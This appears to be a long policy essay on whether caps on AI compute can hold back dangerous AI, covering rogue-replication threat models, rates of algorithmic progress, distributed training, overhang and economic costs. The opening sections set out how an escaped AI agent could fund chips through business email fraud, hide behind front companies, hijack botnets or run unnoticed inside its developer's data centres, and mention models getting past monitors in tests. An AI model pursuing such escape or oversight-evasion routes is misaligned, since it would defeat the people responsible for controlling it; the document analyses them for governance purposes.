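In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, METR (2024) found no decisive barrier to uncontrolled AI agents multiplying until they matched thousands or millions of people. Paying for chips seemed less of an obstacle than METR had expected. If the agents captured 5 per cent of the market in business email fraud, in which criminals impersonate a colleague or supplier, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. With $200 million, they could rent about 9,000 H100 chips for a year, enough to run about 36,000 copies of METR's example model. METR also thought illicit agents had many ways to obtain chips.

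An agent could also save its money for a short burst of activity, as Sotala and Yampolskiy point out. A million dollars would rent 2,500 H100s for nearly a week, or almost 17,000 for a day. The agent might finish before a provider or government became suspicious.

An uncontrolled AI system could instead take over other people's computers. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite estimates that the largest networks of hijacked computers have contained between a few thousand and 350,000 machines. The Slammer worm infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

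Ordinary computers are a poor substitute for a data centre, however. If each one contributed 16 gigabytes of memory, the example model would have to be spread across 63 of them, and each token would pass through them in turn. With a delay of 20 milliseconds at each step, a copy would write less than one token a second instead of 50. Many copies could use the machines at once, so their combined output might still be large. For each copy to run fast, the system would need chips with fast connections, and most of those are in data centres.

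An uncontrolled AI system may be able to steal money more easily than it can spend it on chips unnoticed. A cloud provider would notice a customer using 2,500 H100s, and renting from more providers would create more chances of discovery. Even if the system went undiscovered, it would have far fewer chips than the companies it might have to compete with. OpenAI was using almost 700 times as many as 2,500 H100s in December 2025.

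But a provider can see that a customer is large without knowing that it is an AI system. The American rental limit, for example, would not cover an AI agent using a French front company. Identity checks for all large customers would make it harder for both criminals and AI systems to hide.

An uncontrolled system might never need to leave its developer's computers. The company already has the chips and may be running thousands of copies of the system to do its research. A cap on training runs would not restrict this. The cap on research compute proposed by Larsen and Dean would reduce the number of copies doing capabilities research, and the log they propose of every job could reveal unauthorised work. Staff might still miss it, because newer models have become better at getting past monitors in tests.

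### Whether ideas or experiments hold research back

An AI system that tries to improve itself needs chips to run, to test its ideas, and to train the improved version. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes these uses and notes that people most often equate compute with training alone. Thousands of copies of the system could make rapid progress with few chips for experiments if AI research is limited by a lack of ideas, but most of them would be waiting for results if it is limited by a lack of experiments.

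*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The estimate doesn't show how much progress OpenAI would have made with fewer chips.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses the choices of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, which measures how strongly a company shifts from one to the other when their relative prices change. A value above 1 means that one can readily replace the other.

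The first model gave a value of 2.58, which suggests good researchers can make up for scarce chips. The second model counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models each company could run. It gave a value of about zero, which means extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data can't show which model is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. The estimate of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 is nine times its compute for final training. Assuming the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

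#### Small discoveries and large-scale gains

Many important ideas in AI took few chips to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations used to train two leading open-weight models. Researchers could have developed about half of them with at most eight H100s, or with no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H100 could do that in 28 hours at 40 per cent of its peak speed.

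Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published, so the count leaves out failed attempts and many later tests on larger models. Computing requirements have also been growing. If the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, although researchers with fewer chips might find ways to test it with less computing power.

Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow the discovery of new methods dramatically. This helps explain why the treaty by Scher and colleagues, who include Barnett, also bans dangerous AI research. Inspectors would enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers, which work on companies with human staff. In this respect, the treaty would restrict people more than AI systems, because an AI system working alone has no colleagues who might report it.

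Finding a better training method may bring little benefit without enough computing power to use it at scale. An earlier study estimated that better methods made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retested many of the improvements on small models and estimated a total gain of less than 100 times. Much of the difference came from methods that help more as training gets larger. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the design it replaced at a modest level of performance, and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. They had to extrapolate from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so their figures for the largest models are uncertain.

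If the pattern holds, an uncontrolled system with a few chips could discover a method that mainly benefits whoever has many more. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) is less reassuring, because it finds that some advances help even at low levels of compute. A hundredfold gain would also matter a great deal if an AI system could achieve it in months rather than a decade.

#### Getting more from each experiment

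Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether AI systems can learn more from the same experiments. They set eight research problems, including choosing training data and predicting human preferences. Each AI model or human expert could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. The contestants planned experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI model wrote all the code so that programming skill could not decide the outcome.

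The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months.

The cap in Larsen and Dean's example would cut the compute for capabilities research by a factor of 4.4. If the three-month trend continued and applied to frontier research, better planning would make up for that in about six and a half months. The cap would still delay research, because a laboratory without one would benefit from the same improvement and have more chips.

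Frontier research is also harder than these tests, because it uses thousands of chips at once and often lacks a clear measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few problems this could be chance. They also labelled 540 of the models' final entries and found none with a truly new component. The human experts' entries had none either, so the result is little evidence about whether people are more original under these conditions.

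An AI system can also replace some experiments with thinking. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38 per cent and its total cost by 53 per cent, though the efficiency gain may have been due to chance. Thinking also uses chips, so a system that saved on experiments would still be subject to a limit on its total compute.

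#### Whether improvement could sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI would have to help with research for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They calculated that each additional point on Epoch AI's general index of ability would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9 per cent since programming agents arrived, and thought it was rising.

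That calculation left out skill at planning experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn added it and found that progress could sustain itself under most of the plausible assumptions if AI directed all experiments and companies spent nothing on human researchers. If people still received a third of research spending, progress could sustain itself under fewer of those assumptions, and under none once experiments took more than about 30 per cent.

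Compute also limits how quickly one improvement can follow another. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of each improvement cycle the generation time. Suppose the first cycle takes four months and each later one takes half as long as the last. Infinitely many cycles would then fit into eight months, but only four would fit if training and testing always take at least a month.

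Ord shows that ability can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time between generations shrinks towards zero. A shortage of chips could prevent this by keeping that time long. But growth could still be faster than exponential if each generation brought a larger improvement than the last, so a limit on computing power might leave people little time to react.

An escaped system with 2,500 H100s would need almost four years to train a successor the size of the example model from scratch. A method 100 times as efficient would reduce that to two weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that better software could eventually bring a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. If the whole gain applied to training, the run would take 20 minutes. The third premise therefore depends heavily on whether a system with few chips could find such methods, and whether they would work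 at that scale.

### The hardware gap

*The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* argues against caps for a different reason, which is that a cap could permit a small unsafe AGI while ruling out a safe one. A safe AGI, meaning one that correctly chooses actions that don't harm others, has to work out whom its actions affect. An AGI without that part would be smaller, so the smallest safe AGI probably needs more hardware than the smallest unsafe one.

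A cap below *U* would prevent any AGI, and one above *S* would permit both safe and unsafe AGI. But a cap between the two would permit only unsafe AGI, so a government that lowered its limit to be careful could remove the chance of a good outcome. Nobody knows what *U* and *S* are, so the government couldn't tell whether it was making this mistake.

One reader objected that an AGI built at random has almost no chance of being ethical, so a cap above *S* would offer no real hope. The essay's author replied that the gap matters if the chance is, say, 10 per cent, but also accepted that more compute makes it more likely that somebody will build an AGI at all. This weakens the argument considerably.

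Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that somebody builds an AGI under a loose cap, and a 10 per cent chance that it is safe. The risk of an unsafe AGI is then 54 per cent. Under a tighter cap inside the gap, any AGI would be unsafe, but the risk would still be lower if the chance of anyone building one fell below 54 per cent, a reduction of only a tenth. If half of AGIs were safe under the loose cap, the tighter cap would have to halve the chance. This calculation leaves out any benefits of a safe AGI, which would favour the looser cap.

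Another reader objected that *S* falls as researchers learn how to make AI safe. *S* might be a thousand times *U* today and only twice *U* later, so a temporary cap could give researchers time to close most of the gap. The author answered that *S* means the physical minimum, regardless of the technology people have. But a government setting a cap needs to know what developers can build at the time, and the reader is right that this changes as research advances.

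Safety may not need much extra hardware. When developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, they mostly adjust its existing parameters, which adds little to the computing power needed to run it. Separate monitors do need chips, and a developer short of chips might be tempted to drop the monitors. The essay also acknowledges that *U* and *S* could be equal if every AGI worked out ethics for itself.

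Three researchers, including Yudkowsky, have estimated that a high-end personal computer could probably run an AGI. If they are right, an uncontrolled AI system needs far less computing power than the 16 H100s that MIRI's treaty would leave unregistered, and no cap on data-centre chips could make an AGI physically impossible. A cap could still make AGI harder to discover and train.

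## How better methods, scattered hardware and stored-up progress weaken limits

A cap on training limits the number of arithmetic operations as an indirect way to limit what models can do. Better methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations, so a cap that rules out a dangerous model this year may allow it a few years later. Developers can also achieve more within a cap by running a model for longer, training it on another model's answers, or spreading a training run over many small sites.

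### How long a fixed cap holds

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year. A model that takes *C* operations today will take *C* ÷ *g*ᵗ after *t* years. A developer limited to *C* ÷ *R* can train that model once *g*ᵗ equals *R*, so the cap lasts for

*t* = ln *R* ÷ ln *g*

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundredth of 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest runs of 2025, so *R* is 100. The table shows how long it would take before a model of that class came within reach of a law-abiding developer and of people with a few chips.

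| Who does the training | Operations available | *g* = 3 | *g* = 10 | *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer at MIRI's ceiling | 10²⁴ | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| The owner of 16 unregistered H100s, in a one-year run | 2 × 10²³ | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| The owner of one H100, in a one-year run | 1.3 × 10²² | 8 years | 3.9 years | 2.2 years |

A fixed cap on compute slows AI progress even as better methods weaken the cap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the compute of the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. If methods also improve threefold a year, an unrestricted developer gains a factor of 15 a year from the two together, while a capped one gains a factor of 3. After two years the factors are 225 and 9. Measured in doublings, the capped developer advances at about 40 per cent of the unrestricted pace.

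To stop ability from rising at all, governments would have to lower the ceiling by a factor of *g* every year, as Yudkowsky proposed. At *g* = 10, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty would fall to 10²² FLOP within two years, and the treaty lets anyone train a model with that much computation without asking permission.

Inspectors would also have to watch smaller and smaller clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 and would need about 1,000 in 2024 if better methods cut the computing required threefold each year (*g* = 3). A dollar also buys about 1.3 times as much computing as it did the year before. Together these trends cut the cost of a given ability by a factor of 3.9 a year, so a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million after about three years and five months.

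### Why estimates of *g* differ so much

The usual figure of three comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They fitted a statistical model to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two tests of text prediction, and considered only pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses scores on many benchmarks instead. It estimates how much ability extra compute adds within a family of models, and attributes the rest of the improvement to software.

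MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a simpler approach. For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, it finds the least training compute any model had used so far to reach that score, and measures how fast this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* studies a public contest to train a very small model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates and adds its author's best guess.

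| Source | Estimate of *g* | Plausible range | How long a hundredfold cap would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6, or 2.2 with better data | Not given | 9.8 or 5.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 4.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 2 to 50 | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2 to 50 | 2 years |
| MIRI | 16 or 60, depending on the average used; best guess 20 | 2 to 200 | 1.5 years at the best guess |

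Part of the disagreement is about what to count. MIRI's figure measures catching up, which is how fast developers can reproduce an ability that someone else has already reached. Those developers know the ability is possible, may have read how it was achieved, and can train on the first model's answers. Reaching a new ability is harder, and none of these methods measures it well. The catch-up rate is the right one for setting a compute limit below the level of existing models, and for estimating when criminals could train a model that matches today's best.

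Another part is noise, because few companies disclose their training compute and each trend line rests on a handful of models. MIRI's method gave rates of improvement from 2 to 30,000 times a year at individual levels of ability. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold monthly improvement continued for a year, it would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million times.

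One reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, had produced the high figures. The author removed both, and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× per year while the median stayed at 16×. The reader withdrew that objection but still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly tune their models for well-known tests. But the reader's forecast for the following year implied a thirteenfold fall in the compute needed for a particular score, far above the usual threefold figure.

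Two Alibaba models make the estimates of fast progress more plausible. Qwen3-30B-A3B was released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute.

There are also reasons to think the past rate is too high for a world with a cap. Ho and colleagues assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that dropping this assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine, which Ho calls potentially devastating in the Epoch AI article.

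In their tests of older methods, Gundlach and colleagues attributed 88 per cent of the gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run. These were the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Much of the apparent invention may therefore have been developers using existing methods to build bigger models, which a cap forbids. From the same experiments, Epoch AI calculates an efficiency gain of about 2.2 times a year at 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, a hundredfold cap would last nearly six years.

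But those experiments left out improvements in later training and did not directly test improvements in data. Epoch AI thinks better data accounts for much of recent progress, and notes that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Ten therefore seems a safer planning figure than three for a cap that leaves developers plenty of chips for experiments.

Limits on the supply of chips might slow *g* itself. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argued that most clever methods appeared only because computing became cheaper, since researchers find them by trial and error and drop experiments they can't afford. On this view, a cap on chips would stay effective longer than the formula predicts from past rates, but would eventually fail.

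*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three sources that estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one estimate is for pretraining, another is based on the price of running finished models, and the third is a guess by Dario Amodei.

### How long governments can still act

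*The Closing Window*, which Peter Barnett of MIRI published in August 2026, considers how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. It gives no date by which they would have to act. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, for example, so governments might pass a point of no return and realize it only afterwards.

Barnett lists fifteen ways to lose control of AI development and judges how hard each would be to reverse:

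- Four are reversible, such as states refusing inspections or companies gaining too much political influence.
- Six are difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and better methods for training across many sites.
- Five are almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in methods, a new and much more efficient kind of AI, and the training, public release or escape of a catastrophically dangerous model.

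A dangerous model is hard to take back because it is a file. The largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. A government that deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival, so inspectors would have to check even the small clusters that could run the model.

Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. This conclusion is pessimistic for a ceiling as low as MIRI's, which would keep developers from matching the 2025 frontier for 13 months even at *g* = 60, but it is about right for a ceiling close to the best current models. For example, if developers are allowed a third of the compute they need for a dangerous ability and *g* is 10, they will reach it in less than six months.

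There may also be less time to act than the paper implies. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help people build a more dangerous one. METR thought that Anthropic's models of July 2026 might already have passed the company's early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research. If so, a plan to stop before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model is barely in time at best.

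For now, Barnett recommends preparation rather than a halt. Governments would track existing chips, keep chipmaking equipment in few countries, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying it. They would also fund research into distinguishing training from inference.

Some of that preparation may take longer than a fixed cap would last. Ansari cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in all. A hundredfold cap would last five and a half years only if *g* were no more than about 2.3.

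### Running models for longer and copying their answers

A training cap does not count the compute a developer uses to run the finished model. A model can often do better with more time, by writing out longer reasoning or by trying a problem repeatedly and keeping the best result. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 20 chance of producing a working solution, and a program can check each one, 60 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

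Extra computing when a model is used can replace computing during training. Ansari gives the example of an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers immediately, but perhaps only a hundredth as much, 10²⁴ FLOP, if it can make many attempts or reason at length. The smaller training run would be legal under MIRI's ceiling.

The user has to run the additional work every time, which may not matter to someone who wants one working cyberattack. MIRI's analysis of catch-up progress cites a study in which a language model produced such attacks for about $24 per success. But producing millions of answers a day would take many chips, and a developer trying to reach a very dangerous level of ability this way might need many too. Barnett notes that work on that scale may be possible only in large data centres, which inspectors would already be watching.

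Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, has gone further and called compute thresholds shortsighted. As Ansari summarises her argument, more training compute does not reliably mean more risk, the relationship keeps changing, and thresholds do not account for abilities that emerge from how people use a model.

Defenders of thresholds accept much of this. Matteo Pistillo and colleagues treat thresholds as a practical first filter, used alongside capability tests and monitoring after release. Erben and colleagues propose rules for measuring training compute under the EU AI Act. They would raise the Act's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly, but leave inference as an open problem. Ansari also concludes that thresholds are necessary but insufficient.

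Hooker's critique is a stronger argument against a cap than against the thresholds in present law. If a harmless model exceeds the European threshold, its developer does some unnecessary paperwork, but if a dangerous model falls below a cap, the cap has failed at its only task. A threshold meant to pick out the few most advanced models also has to rise as budgets grow, while a cap meant to keep models below a fixed level of ability has to fall as methods improve.

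Developers can also do more under a cap through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Epoch AI describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, with 40 per cent fewer parameters and about 3 per cent of the training compute. Developers usually count only the smaller model's training, so the total leaves out most of the compute behind its abilities.

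Distillation requires an existing model to act as a teacher, so it mainly helps developers catch up. It would still weaken a cap introduced now, because teacher models already exist. A company could legally run a model from before the cap, collect its answers, and use them to train a new model that stays under the cap. A stricter rule could add the computation used to generate those answers to the new model's total, much as Larsen and Dean would count the production of training data as research. Inspectors would then need records of where the data came from, including answers bought from other companies.

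### Training across many sites

Registration rules rely on large training runs needing a large cluster. Developers prefer a single cluster because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Newer methods train a separate copy of the model on each group of chips for a while, then combine the copies, which greatly reduces the traffic between sites.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled how far this could undermine the draft treaty from MIRI, where Rahman works. The model assumes ordinary internet connections, runs of up to two years, and sites with no more than the 16 H100-equivalents that the treaty leaves unregistered. It multiplies the operations performed by two factors below 1:

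useful compute = operations × η × χ

The first factor, η, accounts for the losses from copies drifting apart and exchanging compressed, less frequent updates. The second, χ, accounts for limited memory. Small sites can't hold a very large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on more text than is efficient.

| Target, after the loss η | Sites | Cost of hardware | Useful compute, after both losses |
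|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's ceiling) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU threshold) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California's threshold) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Rahman concludes that training of this kind could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold without using a cluster large enough to register. But it becomes very inefficient at the largest scales. The $3.8 billion run would require buying and staffing thousands of sites, and would produce a model about as good as one from a single well-designed run a fifth of its nominal size.

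The estimates are best supported for the smallest runs. The largest published run with these methods used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of MIRI's ceiling. For the biggest runs, Rahman extrapolated to up to 250 times more copies than the underlying experiments used. The model also favours the developer by assuming access to tens of trillions of words of good, unrepeated text.

Rahman proposes limiting the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters, and tracking individual chips. Tracking works well against scattered runs because they need more chips than concentrated ones, and cost about three times as much at 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspections, ordinary police work and rewards for whistleblowers would help too, since each additional site gives more people a chance to notice the run.

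#### How long a run is worth continuing

A developer that trains for too long will lose to one that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. Suppose the combined effect of these three grows at a continuous rate *G* per year, and a run has to finish on a fixed date. A run of length *T* must start *T* years before that date, with resources worse by a factor of e^(*GT*). Its total progress is therefore proportional to *T* × e^(−*GT*), which is greatest when *T* = 1 ÷ *G*.

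Rahman uses growth of 1.37 times a year in computing per dollar, 3 times in methods and 3.5 times in spending:

*T* = 1 ÷ (ln 1.37 + ln 3 + ln 3.5) = 0.375 years, or about 4.5 months

Under a treaty that slowed all three, longer runs would become worthwhile. Rahman assumes growth of 6 per cent a year in hardware, 50 per cent in methods and 3 per cent in spending:

*T* = 1 ÷ (ln 1.06 + ln 1.5 + ln 1.03) = 2.03 years, or about 740 days

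The same chips could then perform more than five times as many operations in one worthwhile run. Sixteen H100s at 40 per cent use would perform about 4 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 8 × 10²². A treaty that works therefore makes small clusters somewhat more dangerous, though inspectors also have more time to find a two-year project.

Slowing research helps much more. If methods improve by 50 per cent a year instead of threefold, a hundredfold cap lasts more than 11 years instead of about four. Rahman's 50 per cent is an untested assumption about how well a treaty could restrict research, based on correspondence with the people who wrote MIRI's draft.

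### Whether progress would jump when a limit ended

Critics of a pause often warn about overhang, the chips and methods that accumulate unused while a limit is in force. Suppose governments cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP for two years, but companies keep buying chips, and the largest run they could do grows fivefold a year from 10²⁶ FLOP. When the cap ends, a company could start a run 2,500 times as large as the cap allowed. If governments had also frozen the number of chips, the run could be only 100 times as large.

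Carlsmith, who favours preparing to slow AI down, worries that a jump in AI from such a build-up could harm a society that has had no chance to adapt. Even if the jump only took AI to where it would have been without a pause, people would have less time to learn from the systems in between. Whether the pause was still worthwhile would depend on how much safety research people did during it.

Nobody has seen this happen, because the whole industry has never paused. The indirect evidence points both ways.

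Some of the evidence suggests a rapid catch-up. The AI Futures Project expected Anthropic's six-week delay to set dangerous capabilities back by only a few days. Methods that researchers find on small models can also work on larger ones. In the contest Gundlach studied, the gains were about as large for a model with 1.5 billion parameters as for one with 124 million. Some methods, such as the transformer, become more valuable with scale, so a method that seems modest under a cap might prove very powerful without the cap.

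Other evidence suggests a slower recovery. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. After a pause, developers would need runs lasting months to find out which of their ideas work at large scale. Hard-drive prices also recovered slowly after the floods in Thailand. Because the floods reduced production, they are a better guide to a cap on making chips, under which few spare chips would accumulate, than to a ban on using them.

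Catching up therefore seems more likely to take several months than to happen overnight. That could still be too little time for governments and safety researchers to respond, particularly if AI systems did much of the work of catching up.

One remedy is to raise the ceiling gradually, as Plan A would. Closing a hundredfold gap over five years would mean multiplying a limit on FLOP by about 2.5 each year. If methods improve threefold a year, the combined gain is 7.5-fold a year, half the present 15-fold rate. If methods improve tenfold, it is 25-fold. A fixed timetable for compute could therefore allow very different rates of progress, which is a good reason to base the schedule on measured ability, as Plan A does.

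Raising the limit gradually helps only if the limit ends as planned. If a government withdraws in the second year, most of the gap remains. Limiting the supply of chips reduces this danger because there is less spare hardware, and restricting research leaves fewer untried methods. A cap on research compute offers less protection, since the chips are already running and only have to be reassigned. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company that abandoned the cap could more than triple its capabilities research almost immediately.

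### Who benefits first from better methods

The rate *g* also affects whether AI systems could speed up their own improvement without more chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models this using the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research each unit of compute produces on those tasks. Both must increase fast enough for the speed-up to happen. If AI can do more tasks but needs just as much compute for each, a fixed stock of chips leaves too little compute per task. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress.

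For progress to accelerate, each doubling of the total research effort so far must more than double both the range of tasks and efficiency. The central estimates are 3.45 doublings for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, the second of which is barely enough. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49 per cent of the simulations, including 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest progress in efficiency and none of the fifth with the slowest.

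A cap is therefore likely to fail against people and AI systems in the same circumstances. If *g* is low, a cap lasts for years and AI systems struggle to accelerate their own progress. People can soon train dangerous models with few chips if *g* is high, and AI systems are also more likely to improve themselves explosively. The simulations leave out shortages of chips for training and experiments, so 49 per cent may be too high. The Epoch AI article leans against explosive improvement because of these shortages, but still gives a roughly 15 per cent chance of software improving 100,000-fold within a year once AI has taken over AI research.

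In either world, whoever discovers a new method usually benefits from it first. Increasingly, the discoverer is an AI system working inside a large company that has enough chips to use the method at full scale. Outsiders benefit later, when a company publishes the method or an open-weight developer catches up, which has recently taken about four to eight months. Distillation is an exception because it most helps those who are behind.

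An escaped AI system with 16 chips has the same computing power as a criminal group with 16 chips. It would have to wait just as long for better methods unless it could find them itself, which few criminal groups could do.

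## What limits would cost

A limit on computing power imposes costs immediately, though its effect gradually weakens as AI methods improve. A ceiling on frontier training leaves existing models running and could make chips cheaper for other users at first. A cap on chip production, however, makes computing more expensive for everyone who uses it, including hospitals, film studios and chatbot users.

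### Slower growth

Economists disagree so widely about AI and growth that nobody can firmly estimate what limiting AI would cost. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts in which AI adds from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. The forecasters disagree about whether AI can do work that has no clear measure of success, such as teaching, whether it can make discoveries without human researchers, and how much licensing and liability rules will slow its adoption. A limit would cost little if the low forecasts are right. In Anthropic's most modest scenario, AI raises GDP in 2030 by only 1.6 per cent.

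These forecasts cover AI as a whole, but a ceiling on training would remove only part of it. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) found no very good analysis of what the world would lose if frontier training stopped but people kept fine-tuning current models, improving the software around them and reorganising companies to use them.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, provides a rough substitute. It compares a future where AI only assists people with one where AI agents replace workers and researchers and copy themselves. Across 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, the economy grew by an average of 2 per cent a year with assistive AI and 5.8 per cent with agents. By 2045 the economy with agents was about 3.6 times as large. A few simulations with explosive growth raised these averages, and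 the median advantage with agents was 2.6 percentage points a year.

Sytsma also estimated that getting self-copying agents a year earlier would be worth 60 per cent of one year's GDP in the median simulation, or about $1.4 trillion a month for the United States. A limit that delayed them by a year would cost roughly the same share of GDP. The estimates range from 20 to 380 per cent, and the simulations assume that developers have made the agents safe. They also leave out mass unemployment and energy shortages, so they probably overstate the cost of waiting.

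*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how much a limit would delay AI progress by modeling the length of task that AI systems can complete. If compute grows half as fast, task length does too, so an ability due in two years would take four. At Sytsma's monthly rate, the two extra years would cost about 1.2 times annual GDP.

The cost also depends on the kind of limit. Sytsma's results depended most on how many AI workers a given amount of compute could support and what share of GDP went into computing hardware. A cap on chips would directly reduce the number of AI workers, while a ceiling on training compute would leave plenty of chips to run them but might stop anyone from building an agent good enough to replace a worker.

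The economy could still grow during a slowdown in AI. Plan A's scenario has GDP growth of about 85 per cent by 2032–33, according to Rodriguez and Cox. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor. However, the growth figure comes from a story about how the plan might go, and depends on AI being as transformative as the project expects.

### Losses for investors

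Share prices would fall well before most people noticed slower growth. *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), by an investor who owns AI shares, models a two-year international pause beginning in 2028. In this scenario, spending on training falls by 90 per cent, and clumsy enforcement slows other high-performance computing by 15 per cent.

| Companies | Immediate change in value | Change after one year |
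|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers | −69% | −64% |
| Chipmakers | −56% | −50% |
| Makers of AI applications | −44% | −34% |
| Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle | −34% | −24% |
| S&P 500 companies outside AI | −12% | −1% |
| The whole S&P 500 | −28% | −18% |

The length of the pause hardly matters in this model. A one-year pause cuts the index by 27.5 per cent and a four-year pause by 29.6 per cent, largely because the investor expects regulation to halve the speed of progress after the pause ends. The model also assumes that markets would otherwise expect economic growth to reach 30 per cent a year by 2040. One of its outputs, an $840 trillion loss in the value of AI companies, is nearly twelve times its value for the entire index, so some part of the method is clearly wrong. Its ranking of who loses most is more believable than its percentages.

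A fall in share prices mainly reflects lower expected profits rather than lost output, but it would still reduce many people's pensions. *We need a hardware moratorium now* says that seven technology companies made up 34 per cent of the S&P 500 in early 2026, and that AI investment supplied between 20 and 40 per cent of American growth in 2025. Much of that investment pays for data centres. A cap on chips would make many of them not worth building, whereas companies under a training ceiling could still want them for serving customers.

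### Delayed medicine

The most serious cost of delay may be in lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day, and argues that superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence with a probability *x* of killing everyone then increases life expectancy if

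(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

or whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent.

This compares launching immediately with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, some delay is often best, though usually less than ten years. In many versions of the model, developers should move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. That favors keeping the ability to pause later over using up public patience on a badly run pause now.

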